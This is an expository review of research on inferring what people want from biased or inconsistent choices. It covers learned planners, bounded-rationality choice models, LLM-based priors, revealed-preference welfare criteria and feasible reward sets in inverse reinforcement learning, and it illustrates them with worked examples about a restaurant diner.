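*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how assuming the wrong bias can mislead an observer. A graduate student underestimates the work a paper will take, starts it a month before the deadline expecting to need two weeks, loses sleep over it and still finishes late. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine that acted on this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model instead of choosing one.

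They use a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of its neighbours. The network is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how its predictions would shift after a small change to its internal settings or to the rewards. This makes it possible to fit either one. Write f(w, r; θ) for the policy that the network predicts in world w under reward function r, where θ stands for the settings. The aim is to reduce

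loss(f(w, r; θ), π),

the mismatch between the prediction and the person's actual policy π. If the observer knows r, he adjusts θ and learns how she plans. If he knows θ, he adjusts r and learns what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when a researcher knows neither what a person wants nor how they plan. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. That alone does not rule out the explanation that the person wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible, so each of their two algorithms adds a further assumption.

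The first algorithm requires some tasks whose reward function the observer already knows. It learns the planner from those tasks, holds it fixed, and infers the rewards in the others. The second algorithm assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, uses the network to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts both together to fit what the person did.

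They tested both algorithms on simulated people in grid worlds of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards. Five of the simulated people had biases: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner that looked only a few steps ahead, an overconfident planner that overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result, and an underconfident planner that underestimated it. A sixth was unbiased, and each of the six also had a version whose choices were noisy, for a total of 12. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the reward a perfect planner earns by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum possible.

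| Simulated person | Network trained on optimal choice | Network trained on Boltzmann choice | First algorithm | Second algorithm | Exact planner, near-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Unbiased but noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
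| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average when all used the same kind of network. The gain was largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters when the observer knew some of their rewards. But the network only approximates planning, and the approximation lost about as much reward as learning gained. For an unbiased person, an exact planner recovered 98 percent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered less than 90 percent. Shah and colleagues put the loss higher, concluding that it far outweighs the benefit of learning.

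The paper's results support that claim only for people who choose consistently. The exact planner did better than the learned ones on a naive person even though it assumed the wrong model, probably because anyone who ends up at the best square reveals where it is. But it failed badly on most of the noisy people, and its average was lower than either learning algorithm's. An exact planner that also allowed for noise might have beaten them all. Better networks would also help the learning approach.

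A version of the second algorithm that skips the near-optimal start learned the least about what the person wanted, recovering only 2.6 percent of the available reward. Yet it predicted the unbiased person's moves on new maps better than any other method. It got 72 percent right, compared with 64 percent for the full second algorithm and 26 percent for the exact planner. Some of these differences arise because several moves are often equally good, so even a correct model of the person can predict the wrong one.

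Neither extra assumption is neutral in the diner's case. The first algorithm needs someone to tell the restaurateur, for some evenings, whether dessert is good for the diner. The second favours explanations in which the diner makes few mistakes. She makes no systematic mistakes in the embarrassment model, so if the reward function can include embarrassment, starting the algorithm near optimality will tend to favour bringing the trolley.

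These tests used only simulated people, and real people may plan quite differently in different kinds of task. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle way between learning everything and assuming everything. One candidate, proposed in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is resource rationality, the assumption that people decide as well as their limited time and mental capacity allow. This rules out people who reliably work against their own goals, but the observer still has to specify those limits.

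### Models with one answer and models with thousands

Whether a bias model gives a definite answer depends a great deal on its form. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, analyse one that does. With probability q a person deliberates and takes the best option on the menu. Otherwise she acts on impulse and picks each option in proportion to its pull, w. The probability that she chooses x from menu S is

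P(x, S) = q × [1 if x is best in S, otherwise 0] + (1 − q) × w(x) / (sum of w over S).

They prove that choice frequencies from every menu of two or three options are enough to determine q, the pulls and the full ranking. In their example with four options, x is the least popular on every menu of two or three. It gets 2/5 of the choices when paired with y. When z is added, x gets 11/35 and y gets 12/35. Ranking the options by popularity would put x last, but it is the best option under the model.

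Adding z raises the odds of choosing x over y from 2:3 to 11:12, whereas under the softmax rule they would not change. The odds shift because z draws impulsive choices away from both x and y, but cannot draw deliberate choices away from whichever is best. The data imply that q is 1/5, that x has a pull of 1/10 and that the others have 3/10 each. On a menu of all four, x should therefore go from the least popular option to the most popular, with 28 percent of the choices against 24 percent for each of the others.

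That prediction is testable, and few bias models make one as precise. The model also outperformed several standard ones, including logit, on data about choices between earlier and later rewards. Her choices identify the two parts of the model, but they don't show that the deliberate part is what she really wants, so calling x the best option requires a further assumption. Masatlioglu and Vu mention another reading of the same formula, in which she follows a recommended ranking with probability q and otherwise chooses in her own way. On that reading, x is the recommender's favourite and the option that appeals to her least.

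Other popular models are even harder to identify from choices. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, examine shortlisting, in which a person eliminates options by one criterion and then by another, and two models of limited attention, in which she picks her favourite of the options she notices. Suppose she picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and picks x when all three are available. Although these choices cover every possible menu, 12 versions of the shortlisting model fit them, as do 11 versions of one attention model and 6 of the other.

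The versions differ on her welfare. In one, x is her favourite, and she chose z over x because she overlooked x. In another, x is the worst of the three, and she chose it from the full menu because she was overwhelmed and noticed nothing else.

Real choices show the same problem on a larger scale. Akgün and Gerasimou used an experiment in which 277 members of a knitting website chose between patterns for four dresses, from every possible menu. The choices of 195 members were consistent with perfect rationality. One attention model fitted 75 of the other 82, but in an average of 1,932 ways each. Keeping only the versions closest to rational choice reduced this to about eight. Treating the same 82 people as rational apart from the fewest possible mistakes left an average of 1.5 possible rankings of the patterns per person. In a second experiment, with five ponchos and some menus missing, the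 same attention model fitted every participant, and also every one of 10,000 simulated people who chose at random. A model that fits everyone explains very little, so defenders of Boltzmann rationality have a fair argument for preferring a simple model that fits imperfectly.

In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study when an observer can work out how common each type of chooser is from records that don't show who made which choice. The observer must know in advance which options each type would never take, as vegans never take meat. The researchers prove that the observer can recover the shares only if every type can be paired with a different option that it might choose. A restaurant that records only "dessert" or "no dessert" in a single setting can therefore distinguish at most two types of diner, and it could not tell from these records which type was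 making a mistake.

### Priors from human choices and human writing

If the diner's behaviour cannot show whether embarrassment or present bias is more likely, general knowledge about people might. Researchers have recently tried to learn this from very large collections of choices and text.

The largest attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain language, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses, but not the experimenters' instructions. For people who were not in the training data, Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64 percent to the responses they actually made, compared with 57 percent for specialised psychological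 models. It also worked on new versions of familiar tasks, such as one about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and on logical reasoning experiments, which were not in the training data.

This is a remarkable predictor, but Binz and colleagues tested only how well it predicted or simulated behaviour, reaction times and brain activity, not whether it could recover what a person wanted or which choices were errors. Even a perfect version would give us only the diner's complete policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes we know.

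The psychologists Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *Not Even Wrong*. They argue that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur's training would fit data showing that pattern as readily as it fits real data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether matching people's responses shows that a model works as people do. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64 percent accuracy, but those of artificial players with only 35 percent. This shows that the trained model is specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the training method could fit.

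Centaur may be more useful as a tool for building explicit behavioural models. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. The proposed explanation was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not, and found that people mix the two considerations. The revised rule is short enough to read and fitted as well as Centaur.

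In many laboratory experiments, unlike in the restaurant's records, the researchers also set the goal, such as earning as many points as possible from two slot machines. This is close to what Shah and colleagues' first algorithm needs, which is behaviour in tasks with known rewards. One could train a planner on such experiments and then use it to infer unknown goals elsewhere, though Binz and colleagues did not try this. It would work only if participants really wanted the points and if people make the same kinds of mistakes when choosing dinner as they do in a laboratory.

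Language models trained on ordinary text offer a different kind of prior, about people's likely reasons. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably does so for the small classes, not because Brown comes first in the alphabet. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to thousands of features treats the two explanations as equally plausible. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, and condensed the reasons into a few dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. They then inferred each person's preferences along only those dimensions.

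In experiments with 450 and 449 people, this improved predictions of held-out choices. Predictions improved further when participants could correct statements about what their choices implied, which also let them reject preferences that their choices suggested. The method supplies a prior about what people care about but not about how they go wrong, since it still assumes Bradley–Terry choice. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) keeps an explicit model of planning and uses a language model to supply its inputs. This combination was better than a language model alone at inferring that someone wanted Japanese food when the Japanese restaurant was closed.

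*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models predict people's choices, using 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions for monkeys were closer to what people did than its predictions for people were. Part of the gap between the two correlations may reflect attitudes to risk, since a cautious person who takes a sure $5 over an even chance of $12 is not necessarily irrational. Newer models may predict people better.

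Liu and colleagues also compared what language models and people infer about someone's preferences from her choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. Language models can thus supply much of the shared understanding that Armstrong hoped to get from human judgement, along with its faults. A model with this tendency might attribute the diner's choice to embarrassment rather than present bias simply because embarrassment gives her a good reason for what she did.

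## The case for reporting every preference that fits the choices

Embarrassment and present bias both explain the diner's choices, and an observer who picks one of them needs a prior he can defend. A more cautious observer keeps both explanations, reports every preference that fits her choices, and recommends only what all of those preferences support. Her true preference stays on his list as long as his few remaining assumptions are right, but the list may be too long to support any recommendation.

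### Measuring inconsistency

Afriat's theorem takes this approach to shopping, because it asks only whether some increasing utility function fits. Long lists of real purchases rarely pass exactly, so Afriat proposed an index in 1973 for how far they miss. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain how to read it. Let e be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose that a purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that would have cost at most e times what the person spent. Afriat's inequalities become

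uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s − e × cost of basket t, both at the prices of purchase t),

and the index is the highest e at which some utility levels and positive λs satisfy them all.

The shopper with the apples and loaves spent 9 each week, when the other week's basket would have cost her 6. Adding her two inequalities gives 0 ≤ (λ₁ + λ₂)(6 − 9e), so e can be at most 2/3. An index of 0.67 means that, whatever increasing utility function she has, she could have been just as well off for about a third less money in at least one of the two weeks. If the index were 0.95, some utility function would fit her purchases with at most about 5 percent of her spending wasted in any week.

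The index does not penalise poor timing. Suppose a man buys one apple and one loaf when each costs 1, and two of each when each costs 2. He spends 10 in total, but would have spent 8 if he had bought the larger basket at the lower prices and the smaller one at the higher prices. He still gets a perfect score, because the second purchase may have been for a holiday, when he wanted more food.

Economists have used such scores to measure how well people make decisions, and have linked them to wealth. If the scores reflect a general ability, people who are consistent in one setting should be consistent in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, using two years of each customer's monthly meat and vegetable purchases. The same customers also completed a 22-round experiment in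 which they divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, only one of which would pay out. The average score was almost the same in both settings, 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

Scores were more closely related within the experiment than within the supermarket. Another 302 customers did tasks about risk, sharing money and buying food, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. In the supermarket, the correlations between scores for different foods or different years ranged from −0.05 to 0.19.

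Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may consist of several skills, but noise could explain much of the same pattern. The researchers compared each customer's index with the scores she would have got if her spending shares had been randomly shuffled among her budgets. In the experiment, 77 percent of customers clearly beat their shuffled scores, but only 23 percent did so in the supermarket. An average index of 0.946 is therefore weak evidence that the supermarket's customers were maximising anything. Under either explanation, giving a person a laboratory task won't show how far to trust her choices at dinner.

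### Ranking only what her choices agree on

A low score on Afriat's index reveals that a person is inconsistent, but not what would be good for her. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose a welfare criterion, a rule for saying which of two outcomes is better for a person, that relies only on the consistent part of her choices. They describe each choice by its menu and by its ancillary condition. This is any feature of the setting that may influence her but that someone choosing on her behalf should ignore, such as the order of a list or which option is the default. They call x unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

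she never chooses y from a menu that contains x, whatever the ancillary condition.

P* has no circles. Suppose it had one, so that x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃ and so on, up to a last option that ranks above x₁. If she faced a menu of exactly these options, she would have to choose something, but each option is ruled out by another one on the menu, so the circle is impossible. The proof assumes that she chooses something from every finite menu, but not that her choices make any sense. Without circles, every finite menu has at least one option that nothing else on it beats.

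The pattern of choices that fitted 12 versions of the shortlisting model is a good test. A person picks x over y, y over z and z over x, and picks x when all three are available. She never picks y when x is available, so x P* y, and she never picks z when y is available, so y P* z. She picks z over x from the pair but x from the full menu, so P* doesn't rank x and z, which shows that it need not be transitive. On the full menu, x is the only option with nothing ranked above it. If the observer had never seen her choose from all three, he would also have concluded that z P* x, and the ranking would have been circular.

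Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* ranks more pairs than any other criterion that never overrules a choice. If another criterion ranks x above y even though a person once chose y when x was available, it implies that this choice was wrong. A criterion that never overrules a choice can therefore rank only pairs that P* also ranks.

Respecting every choice can also mean accepting options the person did not take. In an example loosely based on a well-known experiment, a man takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps he really prefers to take nothing, or perhaps thirty flavours overwhelmed him. Under P*, taking strawberry jam and taking nothing are both acceptable when there are thirty flavours.

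If a person's choices under each ancillary condition maximise some utility function, and every menu can occur under every condition, then P* ranks one option above another exactly when all of those utility functions do. Suppose a woman will pay up to $10 for a box of chocolates if she has just written down a low number, and up to $15 if she has just written down a high one. Buying the box for $8 is then unambiguously good for her and buying it for $17 is unambiguously bad, but the criterion gives no answer between $10 and $15. This gap would be narrower if the numbers influenced her less. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that, as such anomalies become small, P* approaches the ranking that economists would get by ignoring the anomalies.

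### What the criterion leaves open

The obvious objection to P* is that it may rank very little, and in the diner's case it ranks nothing. The trolley is an ancillary condition. She has sometimes taken dessert and sometimes declined it, both when the trolley came and when she ordered in advance. If the restaurateur decides that the trolley evenings are a poor guide and drops them, he is left with ten advance orders, two for dessert and eight for none. The two dessert orders still prevent a ranking, so he would have to drop them as well to conclude that she is better off without dessert.

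P* ignores how often a person picks each option, which is the information the softmax rule uses. Choosing dessert once in a thousand evenings would therefore affect P* the same way as choosing it twice in ten. Under Boltzmann rationality a person sometimes chooses even her worst option, so if people do choose that way, P* eventually ranks nothing.

Bernheim and Rangel partly answer this by describing the options more carefully. They would not treat hunger as an ancillary condition, because it changes what a dessert is worth to her no matter who chooses. If she was hungry on the two evenings when she ordered dessert and not on the other eight, her advance orders are consistent and show that she prefers dessert when hungry and none otherwise. To use this answer, the restaurateur must know when she was hungry.

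More choices of the same kind would not help him. Each additional situation gives her another chance to contradict herself, so adding situations can only remove rankings. Asking her about the trolley would not help either, because her answer is one more choice.

The restaurateur can make the ranking more complete only by leaving out some choices. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices in which a person misperceived her options. American visitors to Britain, for instance, often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping in front of a car in this way doesn't show that they want to be run over. The evidence for excluding a choice can come from a test of what the person knew, from psychology or from neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that cues associated with a drug disrupt the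 brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made around those cues should not count. The restaurateur would need similar evidence that the sight of a trolley distorts what the diner expects from dessert. There is a separate dispute about who is entitled to make that judgement.

### When she does not see every option

P* can also give the wrong answer. This is a more serious objection, because the criterion is designed to be cautious. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how this can happen when people overlook options. Its example has four unnamed products, treated here as cereals. A supermarket has two aisles, each with room for two products. Cornflakes and oats go in the first aisle whenever they are in stock. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too bulky to share an aisle, and bran goes in the first aisle only if there is space left after the others are placed.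 A shopper visits only the first aisle. She likes bran best, then muesli, then oats, then cornflakes.

Whenever cornflakes are in stock, the muesli is in the second aisle and she never buys muesli. When the shop has only those two cereals, she buys cornflakes. Cornflakes are therefore unambiguously chosen over muesli, although she likes muesli better.

Masatlioglu and colleagues recover her true ranking of the two by assuming that removing an option that a person overlooks does not change which other options she notices. So if removing an unchosen option changes her choice, she must have noticed that option and liked it less than the one she originally chose.

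| In stock | What she buys |
|---|---|
| All four cereals | Oats |
| All but cornflakes | Muesli |
| Only muesli and bran | Bran |

Removing the cornflakes changes her choice, so she had noticed them and prefers oats to cornflakes. Removing the oats as well changes her choice again, so she prefers muesli to oats, and therefore to cornflakes.

Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that Bernheim and Rangel's refinement would deal with this example by dropping the choices in which she missed something. But the observer would have to know which aisles she visited. Even then, he would have no direct comparison of muesli and cornflakes left, because the supermarket never puts them in the same aisle and so no menu that she saw in full contains both.

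The attention model has weaknesses too. It fails if removing an unnoticed product from a crowded shelf helps a shopper see the others. It also gives no ranking if her choices are consistent enough to satisfy the weak axiom, because removing an option she did not choose then never changes what she takes. She may be choosing her favourite every time, or she may notice only the option she takes.

Under the attention model, the choices above among x, y and z confirm that x is better than y but don't show where z ranks. She may like z best and have overlooked it twice, in which case the conclusion y P* z is wrong.

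In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) replies in general to economists who build models of how people choose. To recover preferences from such a model, an economist has to assume what people care about, whether their judgements are consistent with one another, and how those judgements lead to decisions. Bernheim doubts that anyone knows enough about decision processes to do this reliably in most cases. The warning is fair, but P* does not avoid the problem entirely, because in the supermarket example someone still has to judge whether the shopper saw the options.

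A definite answer can depend heavily on such assumptions. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) models shoppers who all have the same preference but each ignore goods priced above a personal limit. They choose between buying a good and buying nothing. If some shoppers notice the good at every price, the lowest price at which nobody buys it is what the good is worth to every shopper.

Suppose that 80 people in 100 buy a good at a price of 4, 50 buy it at 6, and sales reach zero at 10. The price then rises from 4 to 6. On the usual assumption that everyone notices the good but people value it differently, the 30 who stop buying valued it at between 4 and 6, so each loses at most 2. In Patel's model, all 100 value it at 10 and the 30 stop buying because they no longer notice it, so each loses 6. The 50 who keep buying lose 2 each in both models. The total loss is at most 160 on the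 usual assumption and 280 in Patel's model.

Patel proves that the attention model can fit any sales figures that a standard model of differing preferences fits, provided preferences in the standard model do not depend on income. Sales alone therefore can't show which loss is right. An observer who reported every explanation would have to give the whole range of losses, or find evidence about what shoppers notice.

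### Sets of reward functions

Computer scientists have applied the same caution to sequences of decisions. The feasible reward set contains every reward function compatible with the observed behaviour under stated constraints. Traditionally, one constraint was that the demonstrator behaved optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that the set shrinks considerably when the observer also watches less skilled people, but its method still requires one optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement.

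They describe behaviour by the share d(s, a) of a person's discounted time that she spends taking action a in state s. Her average reward is then r·d, the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a) over all states and actions. Her shortfall under r is

S(r, d) = (highest r·d′ that any behaviour d′ can reach) − r·d.

The observer states a tolerance ε for each demonstrator, meaning the largest shortfall that he thinks she could have. Her feasible set is

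{ r : S(r, d) ≤ ε },

and the joint set consists of the reward functions that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. Otherwise, dividing all of them by a large enough number would satisfy any tolerance.

The diner can serve as two demonstrators, one choosing from the trolley and one ordering in advance, who have the same reward function but make different mistakes. Let Δ be the reward for dessert minus the reward for none, and let ε be 0.1 for both. With the trolley, she takes dessert 70 percent of the time. Her shortfall is 0.3Δ if dessert is better and 0.7 times the size of Δ if it is worse. The shortfall can be at most ε, so Δ must lie between −0.143 and +0.333. When she orders in advance, she takes dessert 20 percent of the time, which puts Δ between −0.5 and +0.125. Together, the two settings narrow the range to between −0.143 and +0.125,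 so dessert could still be good or bad for her.

A new demonstrator can never enlarge the joint set, because she only adds a condition. Kim and colleagues also give a case in which she certainly shrinks it. Let Z be the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and suppose that the new one spends a share α of her time outside them. The set gets strictly smaller if

ε < α / Z.

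To see why, consider the reward function that gives 1/Z to each pair visited so far and nothing to the rest. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under it, so it was in the set. The new demonstrator spends a share α of her time on pairs not visited before, where she earns nothing, so her shortfall is α/Z. This exceeds her tolerance, so the reward function is removed from the set.

More choices therefore help here, whereas under P* they could only remove rankings. The difference comes from the assumptions. Bernheim and Rangel treat two conflicting choices as conflicting evidence about what is good for her. Kim and colleagues assume that a single reward function underlies all the behaviour and that every stated tolerance is large enough to include it, so each new choice can only rule out wrong answers.

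### Learning from people who are all wrong

Shrinking the set of reward functions is useful only if it shrinks towards the right answer. Let d* be the behaviour of a perfect demonstrator, whom nobody has observed. Kim and colleagues measure how wrong the set can be by the furthest d* falls short of optimal under any reward function still in it. If this gap is zero, d* is optimal under every remaining reward function.

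Their first recovery theorem covers demonstrators who are collectively close to perfect. Take any weighted mixture of the demonstrators, and let d be its behaviour and ε its average tolerance. For every r in the set,

S(r, d*) = S(r, d) + r·(d − d*) ≤ ε + ‖d − d*‖₁,

where the last term adds up the absolute differences between d and d* over all states and actions. The bound holds because no reward exceeds 1. If some mixture behaves almost like the perfect demonstrator and has a small tolerance, the gap must be small too.

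The second theorem is more surprising because every demonstrator may be far from perfect. Suppose that r̃ is a wrong reward function, under which d* falls short by more than δ. The observer can rule it out if there is a demonstrator k and a correct reward function r′ that meet two conditions. Demonstrator k's shortfall under r′ must be within δ of her tolerance εₖ, and the perfect demonstrator's lead over her must be larger under r̃ than under r′. Her shortfall under r̃ is

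S(r̃, dₖ) = S(r̃, d*) + r̃·(d* − dₖ).

The first term is more than δ and the second is more than εₖ − δ. Their sum exceeds εₖ, so r̃ is not in the set. If the demonstrators are varied enough to rule out every such r̃ in this way, the gap is at most δ.

Kim and colleagues tested both cases in a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that moved the traveller elsewhere. They compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL, using a tolerance of 0.1 for every demonstrator. In one test, each new demonstrator knew how to handle one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was perfect. In the other, each knew about a single portal and ignored the rest. The figures show the gap for the one reward function each method finally chose, averaged over 20 random maps.

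| Demonstrators | Feasible set, with 1 | Feasible set, with 20 | Maximum entropy, with 1 | Maximum entropy, with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved in the second test because it favours whatever the demonstrators do often. At any portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators didn't know the right action, so their mistake outweighed the one correct example. The feasible-set method allows each demonstrator a limited amount of error, so one demonstrator's competence at a portal can still count when all the others get it wrong.

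A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model scored a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one. The feasible-set method averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that would result from giving every answer the same score.

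These are strong results for learning from poor examples, but the researchers built the demonstrators to suit the theory. Each was reliable on one part of the task and wrong elsewhere in a known way. People who share a bias, such as favouring whatever is in front of them, would not make up for one another's mistakes like this. The measure in the grid test is also incomplete. A reward function that gave every action the same reward would have had a perfect gap of zero, because no action would be worse than any other.

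### The tolerance is an assumption about rationality

Kim and colleagues describe their approach as model-free because it doesn't specify how people make mistakes, but it does specify how large the mistakes can be. If ε is zero, nobody makes mistakes, and only Δ = 0 fits the diner's choices, which matches Samuelson's conclusion that she is indifferent. If ε is 1, every reward function fits, so we learn nothing from her behaviour. The second recovery theorem is especially demanding because the tolerances have to be nearly exact as well as large enough.

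An observer can't work out the right tolerance, ε, from behaviour, because the constant reward function fits any behaviour at any tolerance, even zero. Afriat's index can be calculated from purchases alone only because he assumed that people want more rather than less, which excludes constant utility. Without a similar restriction on rewards, the smallest tolerance that fits is always zero. If the observer sets ε too low, the set loses the true reward function but never becomes empty, because it always contains the constant one, so the observer gets no warning of the mistake.

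When nobody knows the tolerances, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. This works for arithmetic, where someone can mark the answers, but in the diner's case the restaurateur would already have to know, for some evenings, whether dessert was good for her.

He could also give the method, as one more condition, a fact about which behaviour serves her better. Suppose he knows that ordering in advance brings her at least 0.05 more reward per evening than choosing from the trolley. She has dessert on 50 percentage points fewer evenings when she orders in advance, so ordering in advance changes her average reward by −0.5Δ. Δ must therefore be −0.1 or lower, and the range shrinks to between −0.143 and −0.1. He can now be sure that dessert is bad for her, but only because he was told which behaviour serves her better.

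### Picking one reward from the set

A robot or a restaurateur eventually has to act, and different reward functions in the set may call for different actions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing rules for choosing what to do into three groups. The optimistic rule picks any reward function in the set and plans as if it were the true one. The pessimistic rule minimises the largest regret that any of them could cause, which is similar to the worst-case planning in Lavaland. This rule is hard to compute, and it needs limits on the size of rewards because the possible regret is otherwise infinite. The choice of limits can affect the answer. The third rule, which they favour, minimises average regret, which is the same as planning with the average reward function, or centroid.

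Any average requires weights, and equal weights are not entirely neutral. Suppose a traveller at a fork can take a road that leads to one further road, or a road that leads to a choice of two. If every road is equally likely to be pleasant or unpleasant, the second is the better bet, because she can later take the nicer of the two roads. An observer who gives equal weight to all rewards therefore expects her to go that way before he has seen her do anything. Lazzati and Metelli prove that equal weights can favour some policies over others, and construct weights under which all policies count equally in the environment where the observer watched her. It is debatable whether these weights are more neutral, since they treat people's possible behaviour evenly rather than their possible preferences.

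If we assume the person is optimal, the centroid with these weights gives 1 to the action she took in each state she visited and 0 to the other actions there. This is R_π, from Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate greedy pair. If we assume she is a maximum-entropy chooser, the centroid is the logarithm of how often she takes each action. In both cases, averaging over everything her behaviour allows cancels out the hypotheses about her goals, so the centroid describes only her behaviour.

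If the assumed model of behaviour is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment is also optimal under the expert's true reward function. In other environments, it mostly amounts to imitating the expert. Lazzati and Metelli simulated an expert who moved right across a grid for a few squares and then stopped, then reversed the controls so that the "right" action moved the agent left. The plan based on the centroid was to repeat the expert's actions in the squares where the expert had taken them, whereas an expert who wanted to reach a particular square would have pressed "left".

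Kim and colleagues instead compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy that the observer knows, or assumes, to be much worse. They pick the reward function that maximises

r·(average demonstrator − baseline).

This excludes the constant reward function whenever the demonstrators outperform the baseline under some other reward function in the set. It suits language models, where the untrained model is a natural baseline and the demonstrators are better than it at something.

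The diner has no such natural baseline. She has dessert on 45 percent of evenings across both settings. With the original range for Δ, from −0.143 to +0.125, the restaurateur's advice depends on how he picks a value from that range.

| Rule | Value of Δ | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the range | −0.009 | No dessert |
| Largest lead over someone who tosses a coin | −0.143 | No dessert |
| Largest lead over someone who never has dessert | +0.125 | Dessert |

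Someone who tosses a coin to decide has dessert slightly more often than she does, so her lead over him is largest if dessert is bad, but her lead over someone who never has dessert is largest if dessert is good. To choose between these baselines, the restaurateur must already know which of the two eats worse than she does.

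## The case for gathering richer data instead of assuming more

The restaurateur's records show only whether the diner had dessert. He could also have noted how long she took to decide, watched her in more settings, or asked her what she wanted. Some economists and computer scientists argue that observations like these can replace assumptions about how people choose. But the observer has to make new assumptions to interpret the extra data, so the argument depends on whether those are easier to believe or check than the ones they replace.

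### How long she takes to decide

Boltzmann rationality assumes a particular shape for the noise in people's choices. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how little an observer can learn without such an assumption. Let v be a person's utility from x minus her utility from y, which varies from one occasion to the next. She takes x whenever v is positive, and she prefers x overall if v is positive on average. The frequency of her choices reveals how often v is positive, but not how large it is. Suppose the diner takes dessert on seven of ten trolley evenings, when it is worth 1 more to her than no dessert, and declines it on the other three, when it is worth 4 less. She usually takes dessert, but v averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so she prefers no dessert overall.

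Lopsided noise can arise naturally. In one example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket that pays 20 with probability 1/20. Her utility from an amount m is m^α, where α changes with her mood and is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.4. She takes the ticket only when α is above 1, which is 40 percent of the time. But the ticket's expected utility is 2.31 higher than the payment's when α is 1.4, and only 0.83 lower when α is 0.4. Averaged over her moods, it is 0.05 higher. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise, as the softmax rule does, would conclude that she prefers the payment.

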